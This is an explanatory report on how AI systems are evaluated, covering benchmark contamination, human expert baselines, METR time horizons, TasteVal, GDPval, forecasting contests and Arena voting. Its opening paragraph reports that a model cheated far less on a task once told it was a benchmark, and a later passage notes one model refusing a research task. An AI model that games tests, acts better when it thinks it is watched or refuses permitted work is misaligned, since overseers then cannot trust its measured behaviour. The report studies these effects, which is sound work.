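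Models that recognise a test may also behave better during it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task saying it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed (57% to 53%). This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect is general, measured cheating rates will be too low for models that can tell they are being tested.

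### The benchmark ceiling model

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, offer an economic explanation of why good benchmarks are hard to replace. Their model begins with a system's score:

score = true quality + bias + noise / B

The bias includes anything that makes scores predictably misleading, such as contamination. B is the benchmark's validity, which in this model mainly means its ability to tell the best systems apart, a narrower sense than usual. As B falls, the noise has a larger effect and the score becomes less informative.

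B is the total contribution of all the items:

item's contribution = weight × φ(difficulty − capability of the best systems) × (1 − exposure)

The function φ has a single peak at zero, so an item contributes most when its difficulty matches the ability of the best systems. Exposure runs from 0 to 1 and measures how predictable training data or deliberate preparation has made the item. An item with an exposure of 0.5 contributes half as much as a secret one.

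Esposito and Zhang leave φ unspecified, but educational testing has a standard example. If a system has a chance p of solving an item, the information the item gives about its ability is proportional to p × (1 − p). This product is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.09 when it is 90% and about 0.01 when it is 99%. One item that the system has an even chance of solving therefore gives as much information as about 25 items that it has a 99% chance of solving. Items that are far too hard are just as uninformative, since every system fails them.

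As AI improves, the most useful difficulty level for benchmark items rises. Esposito and Zhang assume that harder items need better experts and that each increase in difficulty adds more to the cost than the last. Writing such items requires knowing the field, understanding how AI systems fail and establishing a correct answer where specialists may disagree. Few people can do all of this, and Esposito and Zhang argue that hiring thousands of less expert writers would mostly produce more easy and medium items. They also expect too little investment in benchmarks, because everyone benefits from a good one while its producer pays for it.

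The conclusion about costs depends heavily on these assumptions. Esposito and Zhang assume the accelerating cost rather than derive it. Their model also puts people and AI systems on one scale of difficulty, although an AI system that can solve equations may fail to compare two decimals. A child could write a question that tests this, and it would still separate good systems from bad ones. KataGo's weakness is another exception, since an automated adversary found the positions that defeated it. The argument is more convincing for fields such as law and medicine, where it takes an expert to recognise the right answer.

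As evidence of scarcity, Esposito and Zhang use data on over 1,000 professionals from micro1, a company that recruits experts to train and evaluate AI. The professionals earned on average 15 to 25% more per hour there than in their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter, after allowing for field, credentials and experience. This supports the claim that harder work pays better, but it does not show how much it costs to write an item that separates the best AI systems, or that this cost accelerates.

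micro1 benefits if people believe that expert judgment is scarce and valuable, and Mark Esposito is its chief economist, according to the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government's *Professor Mark Esposito*. He and Liu Zhang also co-wrote *No Last Mile* (2026), which argues that demand for this kind of human work will never disappear. The reasoning about item difficulty does not depend on micro1's data, but the pay figures need confirmation from a source without this interest.

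### Private items, fresh items and scores without a ceiling

Keeping items private makes contamination less likely. Gray Swan does this with its benchmarks, and private tests make up 60% of the weight in Artificial Analysis' index. But outsiders cannot check a private answer key for mistakes, as they can with SWE-bench Verified. The secrecy is also incomplete, because many models run on their developers' own computers, which receive the questions during a test. Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping the items secret but publishing who wrote them, how the writers checked them and when they retire old ones. They also want the organisation in charge to be independent of the companies it tests.

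Fresh items deal with saturation as well as contamination. For Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark led by researchers at Stanford University, scientists write tasks based on their own research, and the team plans to keep adding more. The nine models on its first leaderboard completed between 3.3% and 30% of the tasks, with Claude Opus 5 scoring highest, so the benchmark still separates models well. But expert-written benchmarks tend to be small. The first version of Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks, so the standard error of a 30% score can be as large as 5.5 points. The second-placed model scored 22.4%, so Claude Opus 5's lead is uncertain.

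New items also make old scores incomparable with new ones, unless someone reruns the earlier models. Some researchers have proposed a cycle in which people look for items that the latest model gets wrong, developers train on them, and people then look for new ones. Hardt's group proved that progress in such a cycle can stall after a few rounds.

Better scoring rules can reduce the reward for cheating. AutomationBench-AA, a test in the Artificial Analysis index, gives no credit for a task if the agent breaks a safety rule while doing it. FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, combines automatic tests with a rubric and gives zero to any solution that fails an essential check.

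A benchmark can avoid the 100% ceiling of a percentage score by using a measure with no fixed maximum, such as how fast a program runs or how much profit an agent makes. In AA-Briefcase, a private set of 91 office tasks, Artificial Analysis uses Elo ratings based on pairwise comparisons of task success, quality of analysis and presentation. A rating can keep rising as long as judges can tell which of two pieces of work is better. But the ratings are relative, so deciding whether the best system is good enough for a job requires an outside standard, such as the work of a human professional.

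## How is human expert performance used as a yardstick?

A score of 30% on a hard benchmark might be far above or far below what a professional would get, so researchers measure a human baseline. But the same AI system can score above one human baseline and below another.

### Choices that change a human baseline

Suppose a model gets 70% on a law exam. If students average 60% and practising lawyers average 80%, whether the model beats "humans" depends on which group it is compared with. Familiarity with the work matters as well as qualifications. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, times skilled programmers on tasks they have not seen before. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these programmers probably take longer than people who do equivalent work every day.

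Pay affects how hard people try, and time limits affect how many of them succeed. According to the blog post *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, METR's programmers earned extra for speed or success and had up to eight hours per task, while the AI models had no time limit. A person who needed more than eight hours to solve a task therefore counts as failing it.

Researchers also decide which tools people may use. *WeirdML Time Horizons* points out that METR allowed people to use language models on some of its tasks. This help makes people faster, so an AI system looks weaker by comparison. Practice with the testing software has a similar effect, because people new to it spend part of their time learning it.

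Finally, researchers have to choose whether to compare a model with the average expert attempt or the best one. If experts' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, the best of two experts will score about 66 on average, the best of three about 68, and the best of ten about 75. A model that scores 70 beats the average expert by 10 points but usually loses to the best of ten.

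The right baseline depends on what the researcher wants to know. A company that might replace freelancers with an AI system needs to know how well its usual freelancers perform with their usual tools. A claim that a system is better than any human expert requires a comparison with the best experts, who are paid well and given enough time.

### What researchers disclose about their baselines

Readers can judge a baseline only if its authors describe these choices. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose rules for how AI developers should report tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. For a human baseline, their standard asks a developer to:

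- describe the people who took part and how the developer recruited them;
- give their scores and explain any differences between their test and the AI system's;
- describe how the developer got people to perform at their level, which would include such things as instructions and pay.

A developer without a human baseline should explain why one would be unsuitable or impractical, and offer another point of comparison.

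McCaslin and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by K. Wei and others on the common fault of reporting that a model scored "above human average" without saying how expert the humans were. The standard covers only reporting, so a developer could follow every rule and still have a poor baseline, but readers could at least see that it was poor.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found that none fully met it. All three included some of the recommended details, but many of these appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none of the reports.

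Academic benchmarks have similar gaps. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined the papers behind 101 benchmarks that test whether models can interpret images. Of these, 49 had a human baseline and 47 gave a numerical score for it. Only one stated a time limit for the people, and only one gave the resolution of their screens. Either detail could considerably change the human score on a task such as finding a small object in a large photograph. The researchers may have controlled these conditions without reporting them, but then nobody else can repeat the measurement.

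### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) shows how much work a careful human baseline takes. It tests whether AI models are as good as human experts at deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, a skill Jaffe and Sherburn call experimental taste. The benchmark has eight AI research tasks, which they keep secret to prevent contamination.

They published one unused task as an example. It involves choosing at most 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data for a small language model from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages. A scoring program then measures how well the trained model predicts new text in each language and averages the nine results.

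The person or model under test plays the Researcher, who describes experiments in words but never writes code. In the example, the first experiment gives each language an equal share of the 500 million tokens without filtering. A separate AI agent, the Coder, builds the dataset, trains the model and reports the score. The Researcher then uses the report to design the next experiment.

Jaffe and Sherburn used the same Coder, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for every run, so differences in programming skill do not affect the results. They did not tell the Coder whether the Researcher was a person. Each run allows 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100, a chip for training AI, and 120 hours in total. The Researcher's own thinking does not count towards the 40 hours. The Researcher sees each attempt's score on one set of data, but the final result comes from a second, hidden set.

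For the human baseline, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 researchers who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each had experience related to their task and spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

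Some of these choices make the baseline hard to beat. With 24 experts spread across eight tasks, the baseline is the best of an average of three attempts per task, while a model's result is its average over six runs per task. Other choices may have held the experts back. Many researchers now use AI in their work, and the experts had to learn how to write instructions for the Coder. An automatic monitor rejected about six of their proposals per run, mostly for being too vague, compared with fewer than one for the best models. The experts' rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten hours of computing than in the first ten. Rejected proposals used no computing time, so the rejections probably had little effect on the experts' scores.

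### The compute multiplier

Jaffe and Sherburn measure experimental taste by how little computing a Researcher needs to reach a given score:

compute multiplier = expert's computing hours to reach a score / model's computing hours to reach the same score

Suppose an expert uses all 40 hours to reach their final score, and a model reaches the same score after 20. The model's compute multiplier is 40/20 = 2x. If the model instead finishes below the expert, the comparison uses the model's final score. If the expert had passed that score after 10 hours and the model needed all 40, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25x.

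This comparison works badly for models that are much better or worse than the experts. For example, once a model has passed the expert's best score, further improvement doesn't change its multiplier. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 and convert the result using an estimate of how Opus 5.0 compares with the experts. If a model were twice as efficient as Opus 5.0, and Opus 5.0 were 1.3 times as efficient as the experts, the model's multiplier would be 2.6x.

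The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a compute multiplier of 2.3x, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because results varied greatly between tasks, and Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight. The whole interval is above 1x, which is fairly good evidence that the model was more efficient than the experts. The intervals for the next two models, Claude Fable 5.1 (1.72x) and GPT-6 Astra (1.60x), include 1x.

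Opus 5.5 was also cheaper, at an average of $282 per run, including the Coder and the computing, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The budget for one expert would have paid for about 32 runs. Most of the experts' cost was wages, since the median expert worked 67 hours and Jaffe and Sherburn value an hour at $119.

### Two growth rates from the same runs

Jaffe and Sherburn also calculate a performance multiplier, which ignores how quickly the Researcher reached the result:

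performance multiplier = (model's final score − score of a naive solution) / (expert's final score − score of a naive solution)

A model that finishes halfway between the naive solution and the expert's result gets 0.5x, and one that matches the expert gets 1x. The two measures give very different impressions of the same models:

| Model | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
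| GPT-4 | 0.03x | 0.22x |
| GPT-5 | 0.12x | 0.53x |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28x | 0.70x |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84x | 1.01x |
| Best human expert on each task | 1x | 1x |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60x | 1.13x |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30x | 1.14x |

From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose more than eightfold, but the performance multiplier rose by only 63%. The compute multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, and has doubled every 3.0 months since then (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant change of pace. At the current rates, ability would grow 16-fold in a year as measured by the compute multiplier and about 1.8-fold as measured by the performance multiplier.

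The measures can diverge because progress on a task usually slows over time. Suppose an expert gets 90% of the way to their final score in 10 hours and needs another 30 hours for the rest. A model that takes 40 hours to reach the 90% mark has a performance multiplier of 0.9x and a compute multiplier of 10/40 = 0.25x. A slightly better model that matches the expert after 40 hours scores 1x on both. Its final result is only 11% better than the first model's, but its compute multiplier is four times as high.

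Both figures are valid, but the compute multiplier matters more to a laboratory whose research is limited by computing time, because a Researcher with a 2x multiplier gets the same result in half the time. The performance multiplier matters more to someone who cares about the quality of the final product.

When Jaffe and Sherburn put their post-2025 growth rate for the compute multiplier into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model, its median date for artificial superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They describe this as a naive extrapolation. It assumes, among other things, that their findings on eight small tasks also hold for the largest AI projects.

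The tasks differ from real AI research in some important ways. They provide quick, reliable scores, whereas researchers often have to work out how to measure progress. On versions of four tasks without the scoring program, Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12x to 0.54x. The experts had not attempted these versions, so the 0.54x figure compares Opus 5.0 without the scoring program to experts who had it. The benchmark also does not test the choice of which problems to work on.

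Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI systems' final submissions by originality, and none contained an invented component. Neither did any of the experts' submissions, of which 20% used standard recipes, 72% combined existing methods and 8% modified one. The comparison shows that neither the experts nor the models invented anything new in 40 hours of computing, whereas the AI results alone might have suggested a weakness of AI.

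The experts were better than Fable 5.1 at judging whether a result was real. Those with the strongest runs first measured how much the score varied when nothing had changed, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

### METR's time horizon

TasteVal scores models and experts on the same scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the time people take on each task to measure how hard it is. It proposes a measure called the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate.

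METR calculates the time horizon in three steps. It first pays people with relevant experience to do each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people take one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. METR then runs an AI model on each task, usually six times, and a program checks whether it succeeded. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. In simplified form, the curve is

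chance of success = 1 / (1 + (human time / time horizon)^slope)

When the human time equals the time horizon, the fraction inside the brackets is 1 and the chance of success is 50%. A model with a time horizon of two hours and a slope of 1 has an 80% chance of completing a 30-minute task, so its 80% time horizon is 30 minutes. It has a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

In a two-hour time horizon, the two hours refer to how long the tasks take a person, whom METR suggests thinking of as a new employee or a freelancer. The model may finish in a few minutes, so the figure doesn't mean that it can work alone for two hours. It also doesn't mean that the model can do anything a person can do in that time, because the measure covers mostly programming, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear instructions.

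A model with a two-hour horizon may always succeed on some two-hour tasks and always fail on others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with human time. Difficulty barely increased between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, but rose fairly steadily outside that range. Extending an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

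### Timing people on very long tasks

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes METR's best-known result, that time horizons have grown exponentially, doubling slightly less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the exact number literally, because the test has few very long tasks and the human times for those are more often guesses.

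METR has struggled to make its test long enough. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. An update in January increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). Since May, METR has warned that any horizon above 16 hours is unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but the results were not enough to set an upper limit on the model's abilities.

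In November, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, but the human times for these are estimates, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. The update also includes more open-ended work. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of them useful.

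Cost is one reason to estimate human completion times instead of measuring them. At TasteVal's rate of $119 an hour, timing three people on a 200-hour task would cost about $71,000, and a hundred such tasks about $7 million. Some people would also give up or fail, and AI models could improve considerably in the months it takes to collect the times.

Leaving out failed attempts can also make a task seem shorter than it is. Suppose one person finishes a task in four hours, another in six, and a third gives up after eight. The geometric mean of the two successful times is about 4.9 hours, although the third person would have needed more than eight. More people are likely to fail at longer tasks, so the average for those tasks will depend more on unusually fast workers.

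ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to account for failed attempts, which raised models' time horizons by 28 to 47%. Opus 4.6's horizon would rise from 12 hours to roughly 15 to 18. METR, however, cautions that its programmers may be slower than people who know the work. If so, the tasks are shorter than METR's figures suggest, and so are the horizons. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

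The growth rate is much more dependable than the individual horizons. In all of ErnestScribbler's variations, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. If people took twice as long on every task as they should have, every model's horizon would be twice as long, but the doubling time would not change. An error that grows with task length could change the trend, for instance if METR assigned its best programmers to its hardest tasks. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

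Low motivation among the people tested could cause an error of this kind. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a forum discussion, gets the absurd number in its title from a different definition of the time horizon, based on where human and AI performance intersect. By that definition, Opus 4.5 had basically caught up with METR's human baseline. If better-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, its horizon would fall to 35.9 minutes, but the estimated date for reaching human level would only move from early to late 2026.

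### Forecasting against professionals

In a forecasting contest, people and AI systems predict events that have not happened yet, such as the outcome of an election. Their predictions are scored against what happens, so the contest needs no expert judge or answer key, and nobody can leak the answers into a model's training data. The disadvantages are that organisers have to wait for the results and that a good forecaster can be unlucky, since an event correctly given a 70% chance will still not happen three times in ten.

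Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of AI forecasting bots. In summer 2026, ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 93.5% of the time, so the result gives no reason to think that either team was better.

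It also does not prove they were equal. The reported significance level implies a standard error of about 3 points, so the true gap could plausibly be about 6 points in either direction. Even a gap of that size would be a large change from the second quarter of 2025, when the professionals led by 20 points.

The result here also depends on which forecasters are compared. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by about 12 points per question. Individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. The contest therefore supports the conclusions that a team of the best bots roughly matches the professionals, that the best individual forecasters are still human, and that bots as a whole are clearly worse.

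De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems became statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on the benchmark ForecastBench in July 2026. He works with a company that makes AI forecasters, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best humans.

### Physicians and Microsoft's diagnosis system

The conditions under which human experts are tested matter especially in medicine, where physicians rarely work alone from memory. In June 2025, Microsoft reported in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that its diagnosis system MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 85.5% of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with about 20% for physicians. But the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks, search engines or AI tools.

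Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* describes a second Microsoft study, published in *Science* in October 2026. This time the generalist physicians could use reference materials. They and MAI-DxO worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and the physicians 36%. The reference materials may partly explain why the physicians scored higher than in the first study, but other differences between the studies could also have contributed.

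The second study's conditions were closer to normal practice, but a generalist with a very puzzling patient would usually consult a specialist, so neither human score is a good estimate of how often hospitals diagnose such patients correctly. The second study also included more typical emergency cases, which are a fairer test of a generalist. The physicians did better on these and the gap was smaller, with the system scoring 80% and the physicians 47%. This is good evidence that the system beats generalists at this kind of simulated case. A comparison with ordinary care would need physicians who can consult colleagues and refer patients as usual, and real patients, whose symptoms nobody has already written up as a case.

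## How reliable are human judges?

Forecasts can be checked against what happened, and answers to published medical cases against the known diagnosis, but somebody has to judge how good a sales presentation or a care plan is. Even careful experts often disagree about such work, and using a different kind of judge can reverse the result.

### How GDPval collects expert judgments

To build GDPval, OpenAI's test of office work, Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector they chose the mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay, for a total of 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and film editors. They screened the professionals who applied to write tasks with an interview, a background check and a quiz, and accepted fewer than 10% of them.

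The full set has 1,320 tasks, at least 30 per occupation. Other people reviewed each task at least three times, and its authors revised it between reviews. Patwardhan and colleagues reproduce one task on a conference poster. In it, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn a document listing the steps for handling reservations and a set of screenshots into a well-designed PDF procedure for the rest of the team.

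Experts graded a subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation. Each model did every task three times, and three experts each made a blind comparison of every attempt with the professional's work, for a total of 220 × 3 × 3 = 1,980 comparisons per model. The average comparison took over an hour, so grading one model took at least about 2,000 expert hours, or roughly a year's work for one full-time employee.

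Judging is also the main cost when people use the models for real work. GPT-5 finished tasks about 90 times as fast as a professional, or in roughly 4.5 minutes instead of 404. But suppose that a professional spends 109 minutes reviewing the result and redoes the task whenever the model's work is not good enough, which Patwardhan and colleagues put at 61% of the time. The average task then takes

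4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes,

which is only 1.12 times as fast as doing it without the model.

### The first results and the latest ones

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, from 2025. The experts rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's own GPT-5 ranked below it. OpenAI had no commercial reason to put a rival first, which makes the grading more credible.

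"Wins or ties" is a generous measure. A model that tied every comparison would score 100% without beating a single professional. Two equally good workers who tied 10% of the time would each win 45%, so each would have 55% wins or ties. Parity on this measure is therefore somewhat above 50%, where the poster puts it. The public GDPval leaderboard also reports the share of outright wins, which Epoch AI shows by default.

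Scores have since risen substantially. The top model on the 2026 poster had roughly 74% wins or ties. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) lists scores of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The results table labels these figures "wins or ties" but does not identify the graders, so they may not be directly comparable with the expert verdicts of 2025. The instructions and reference files for the 220 tasks have been public since 2025, so developers can practise on them.

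OpenAI's later announcements have moved away from comparing its models with professionals. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), from July, instead reports ratings from GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis' version of the test, which compares models with one another. GPT-5.6 Sol is rated 1,748 and Claude Fable 5 is rated 1,760. The September announcement of GPT-6 Astra had no GDPval score, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026). The most recent prominent comparison with professionals is therefore still the one from April, which is several model generations old.

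OpenAI still uses GDPval in research such as *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), a December study of whether business departments adopted a new model faster when it had improved more on their kind of task. Across 19 departments, the correlation between improvement and adoption speed was 0.34 for GPT-5.6, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). That accounts for about 12% of the variation. With only 19 departments, chance alone would produce a correlation at least as strong about 15% of the time. This is weak evidence that GDPval scores predict use, though many things besides quality affect which tools a department adopts.

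GDPval also leaves out much of office work, because its tasks come with full instructions and involve no conversation with clients or colleagues. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what the task required. Models did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours.

### What the experts disagreed about

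GDPval's judges agreed 71% of the time, counting a tie against a win or a loss as half an agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues also tested the verdicts by showing some of GPT-5's losses to new experts. The experts judged the model's work better than the professional's in about 23% of the new ratings, usable but not as good in about 48%, and bad or worse in about 29%, including 3% in which they called it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong.

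Turning 23% of GPT-5's losses into wins would be the wrong way to correct its score. Rechecking only the losses makes the model look unfairly judged, and new experts would probably overturn some of the wins too. If a model won 40 of 100 comparisons and lost 60, overturning 23% of the losses would raise its score to about 54, but overturning the same share of wins as well would leave it at about 45.

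Disagreement of this kind has a predictable effect on scores. Suppose a model's work is truly better on 90% of tasks, but each judge picks the wrong piece 20% of the time, at random. Two such judges would agree 68% of the time, close to GDPval's figure. The model's measured win rate would be

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%.

Random mistakes pull every score towards 50%, making a strong model look weaker and a weak one look stronger. Averaging more votes does not correct this, but taking the majority verdict of three judges on each piece helps. It cuts the error rate from 20% to about 10% and raises the measured score to 82%.

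Patwardhan and colleagues also found that agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to distinguish from a professional's. Expert judgment is therefore least reliable when a model is close to human level, which is when people most want to know how the two compare.

The experts had to write down the reasons for their verdicts, and Patwardhan and colleagues used a model to sort these reasons into categories. Factual errors came up in only 2 to 3% of samples for each of four models. Missing content and poor formatting were more common. Broken formatting affected 5.1% of GPT-5's samples and 2.6% of Claude's, and Claude did particularly well on documents where layout matters.

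Appearance measurably affected the results. Over half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. When the researchers told it to convert its documents to images and inspect them before finishing, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. They also told it to check its work for correctness in the same instructions, so formatting may not explain the whole gain. Still, an expert who cares mainly about accurate figures could rank these two models differently from one who has to present the document to a client.

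### How writing style reveals the author

The files had no labels, but the judges could sometimes have recognised the author from the writing. OpenAI's models and Grok had their own habits, and Claude often wrote in the first person. A judge who has used these systems may notice these habits without trying.

Judges who recognise the source of a piece of work could bias the scores in two ways. A judge who dislikes AI only needs to work out which piece a person wrote to vote against the other. If a model is exactly as good as the professionals, but judges recognise its work in 30% of comparisons and always vote against it, its win rate would fall from 50% to 35%. A judge who trusts one company's products could also favour them over a rival's, which would change the models' ranking.

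Nobody knows how large these effects were in GDPval. Researchers could find out by asking judges to guess the author after each verdict, then comparing the verdicts where they guessed correctly with those where they didn't. Rewriting all the work in one neutral style would hide the author better, but it would also remove something the judges are supposed to assess, such as a lawyer's choice of words in a letter.

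### Machine translation and the claim of human parity

Machine translation shows how much a result can depend on the choice of judge. In March 2018 a Microsoft team announced in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan et al., 2018) that its system had matched human translators on Chinese news. The team had asked bilingual crowd workers to score translations from 0 to 100, one sentence at a time. It defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores for the machine and the human translators.

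Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) repeated the comparison in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, using the same system's translations but professional translators as judges. The translators compared human and machine versions of single sentences and of whole documents. They judged adequacy by whether the translation conveyed the meaning of the Chinese, and fluency from the English alone.

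| What the translators judged | Preferred the machine | Tie | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Adequacy, whole documents | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency, whole documents | 22% | 29% | 50% |

When judges compared single sentences for adequacy, the machine was slightly ahead, though not significantly. The human translators were ahead when judges saw whole documents, and a lead that large would appear only about 3% of the time if the two were equally good. Some mistakes can't be seen in a single sentence. For example, a system that translates each sentence separately may give the same product three different names, each of which looks fine on its own.

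The fluency results suggest that context was not the only problem, because the professionals preferred the human English even in single sentences. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral et al., 2018) compared professional translators with non-experts and found that the professionals agreed with one another more and were better at telling human translations from machine translations. It also found that part of the Chinese test text had been translated from English, and that the system had not reached parity with human translation on text originally written in Chinese.

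A larger study, *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag et al., 2021), confirmed that the choice of judges affects the results. Professional translators marked every error in the output of leading systems from a 2020 competition, with the whole document in view. A major error usually counted for 5 points, a minor one for 1 and a minor punctuation error for 0.1. The professionals' ranking differed substantially from that of the competition's crowd workers, and they clearly preferred the human translations.

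The scoring scheme helps explain how this can happen. Suppose one translation reads beautifully but says that profits rose when the original says they fell. Another is accurate but has two clumsy phrases. The first loses 5 points and the second only 2. A crowd worker who gives each a quick overall mark may well prefer the first.

Later evaluations adopted parts of this method. The annual Conference on Machine Translation has used professional error marking to test automatic metrics since 2021. For its main competition in 2024, it used a cheaper version in which annotators highlight errors, which forces them to read closely, and then give an overall score without classifying each error. These studies show that the parity claim depended on judges who could not see the remaining differences. They do not show that current systems are worse than human translators, since language models have long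 overtaken the systems of 2018 and 2020.

### Public voting on Arena

Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena, uses a much larger and less selective group of judges. A visitor types any question and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for one answer or for a tie, and only then learns the models' names.

Arena turns the votes into ratings with a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model, which finds the ratings that would make the recorded votes most likely. It uses the same relationship between ratings and expected scores as Elo, but analyses all the votes together instead of updating the ratings after each one. If model A wins 60 of 100 votes against model B, the best-fitting gap is 70 points. With many models, the method also uses indirect evidence, such as how A and B each did against C.

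Public voting has advantages over GDPval because the questions are new and come from people who want an answer, and because votes cost almost nothing to collect. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), who run the voting site, compared votes with expert opinions. The experts were graduate students at the University of California, Berkeley, who could look up facts before deciding. They agreed with the public in 72 to 83% of cases, and with each other in 79 to 90%. However, the comparison used pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo faced clearly weaker models. Agreement would probably be lower for pairs of leading models, whose differences are harder to see.

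Voters can also prefer an answer for reasons unrelated to whether it is right. In August 2024, *Does Style Matter?*, by Arena's researchers, analyzed how length and formatting affect votes. The researchers added to the statistical model the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. The method estimates how much each feature helps an answer win votes and subtracts that from the ratings.

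Suppose a model wins 57% of its votes against another model, which gives it a lead of 49 points. If its answers are longer, and that much extra length usually adds 30 points, its adjusted lead is 19 points. In Arena's data, length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

Adjusting for length can overcorrect, because a longer answer sometimes wins by including something useful that the shorter one leaves out, and the calculation cannot fully separate this from padding. Neither ranking is simply the correct one, since the unadjusted ranking estimates which answers people choose, while the adjusted one estimates which they would choose if the answers looked alike.

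### The dispute over private testing

Developers have a strong incentive to design models for Arena's voters. In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place, but it turned out to be an experimental version adapted for conversation. The version Meta had released to the public ranked 32nd when Arena added it.

Later that month, Singh and colleagues (2025) published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which argued that Arena's practices favoured a few large companies. They found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models had together received about 30%. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which makes competing models, but much of their evidence came from records that others could check.

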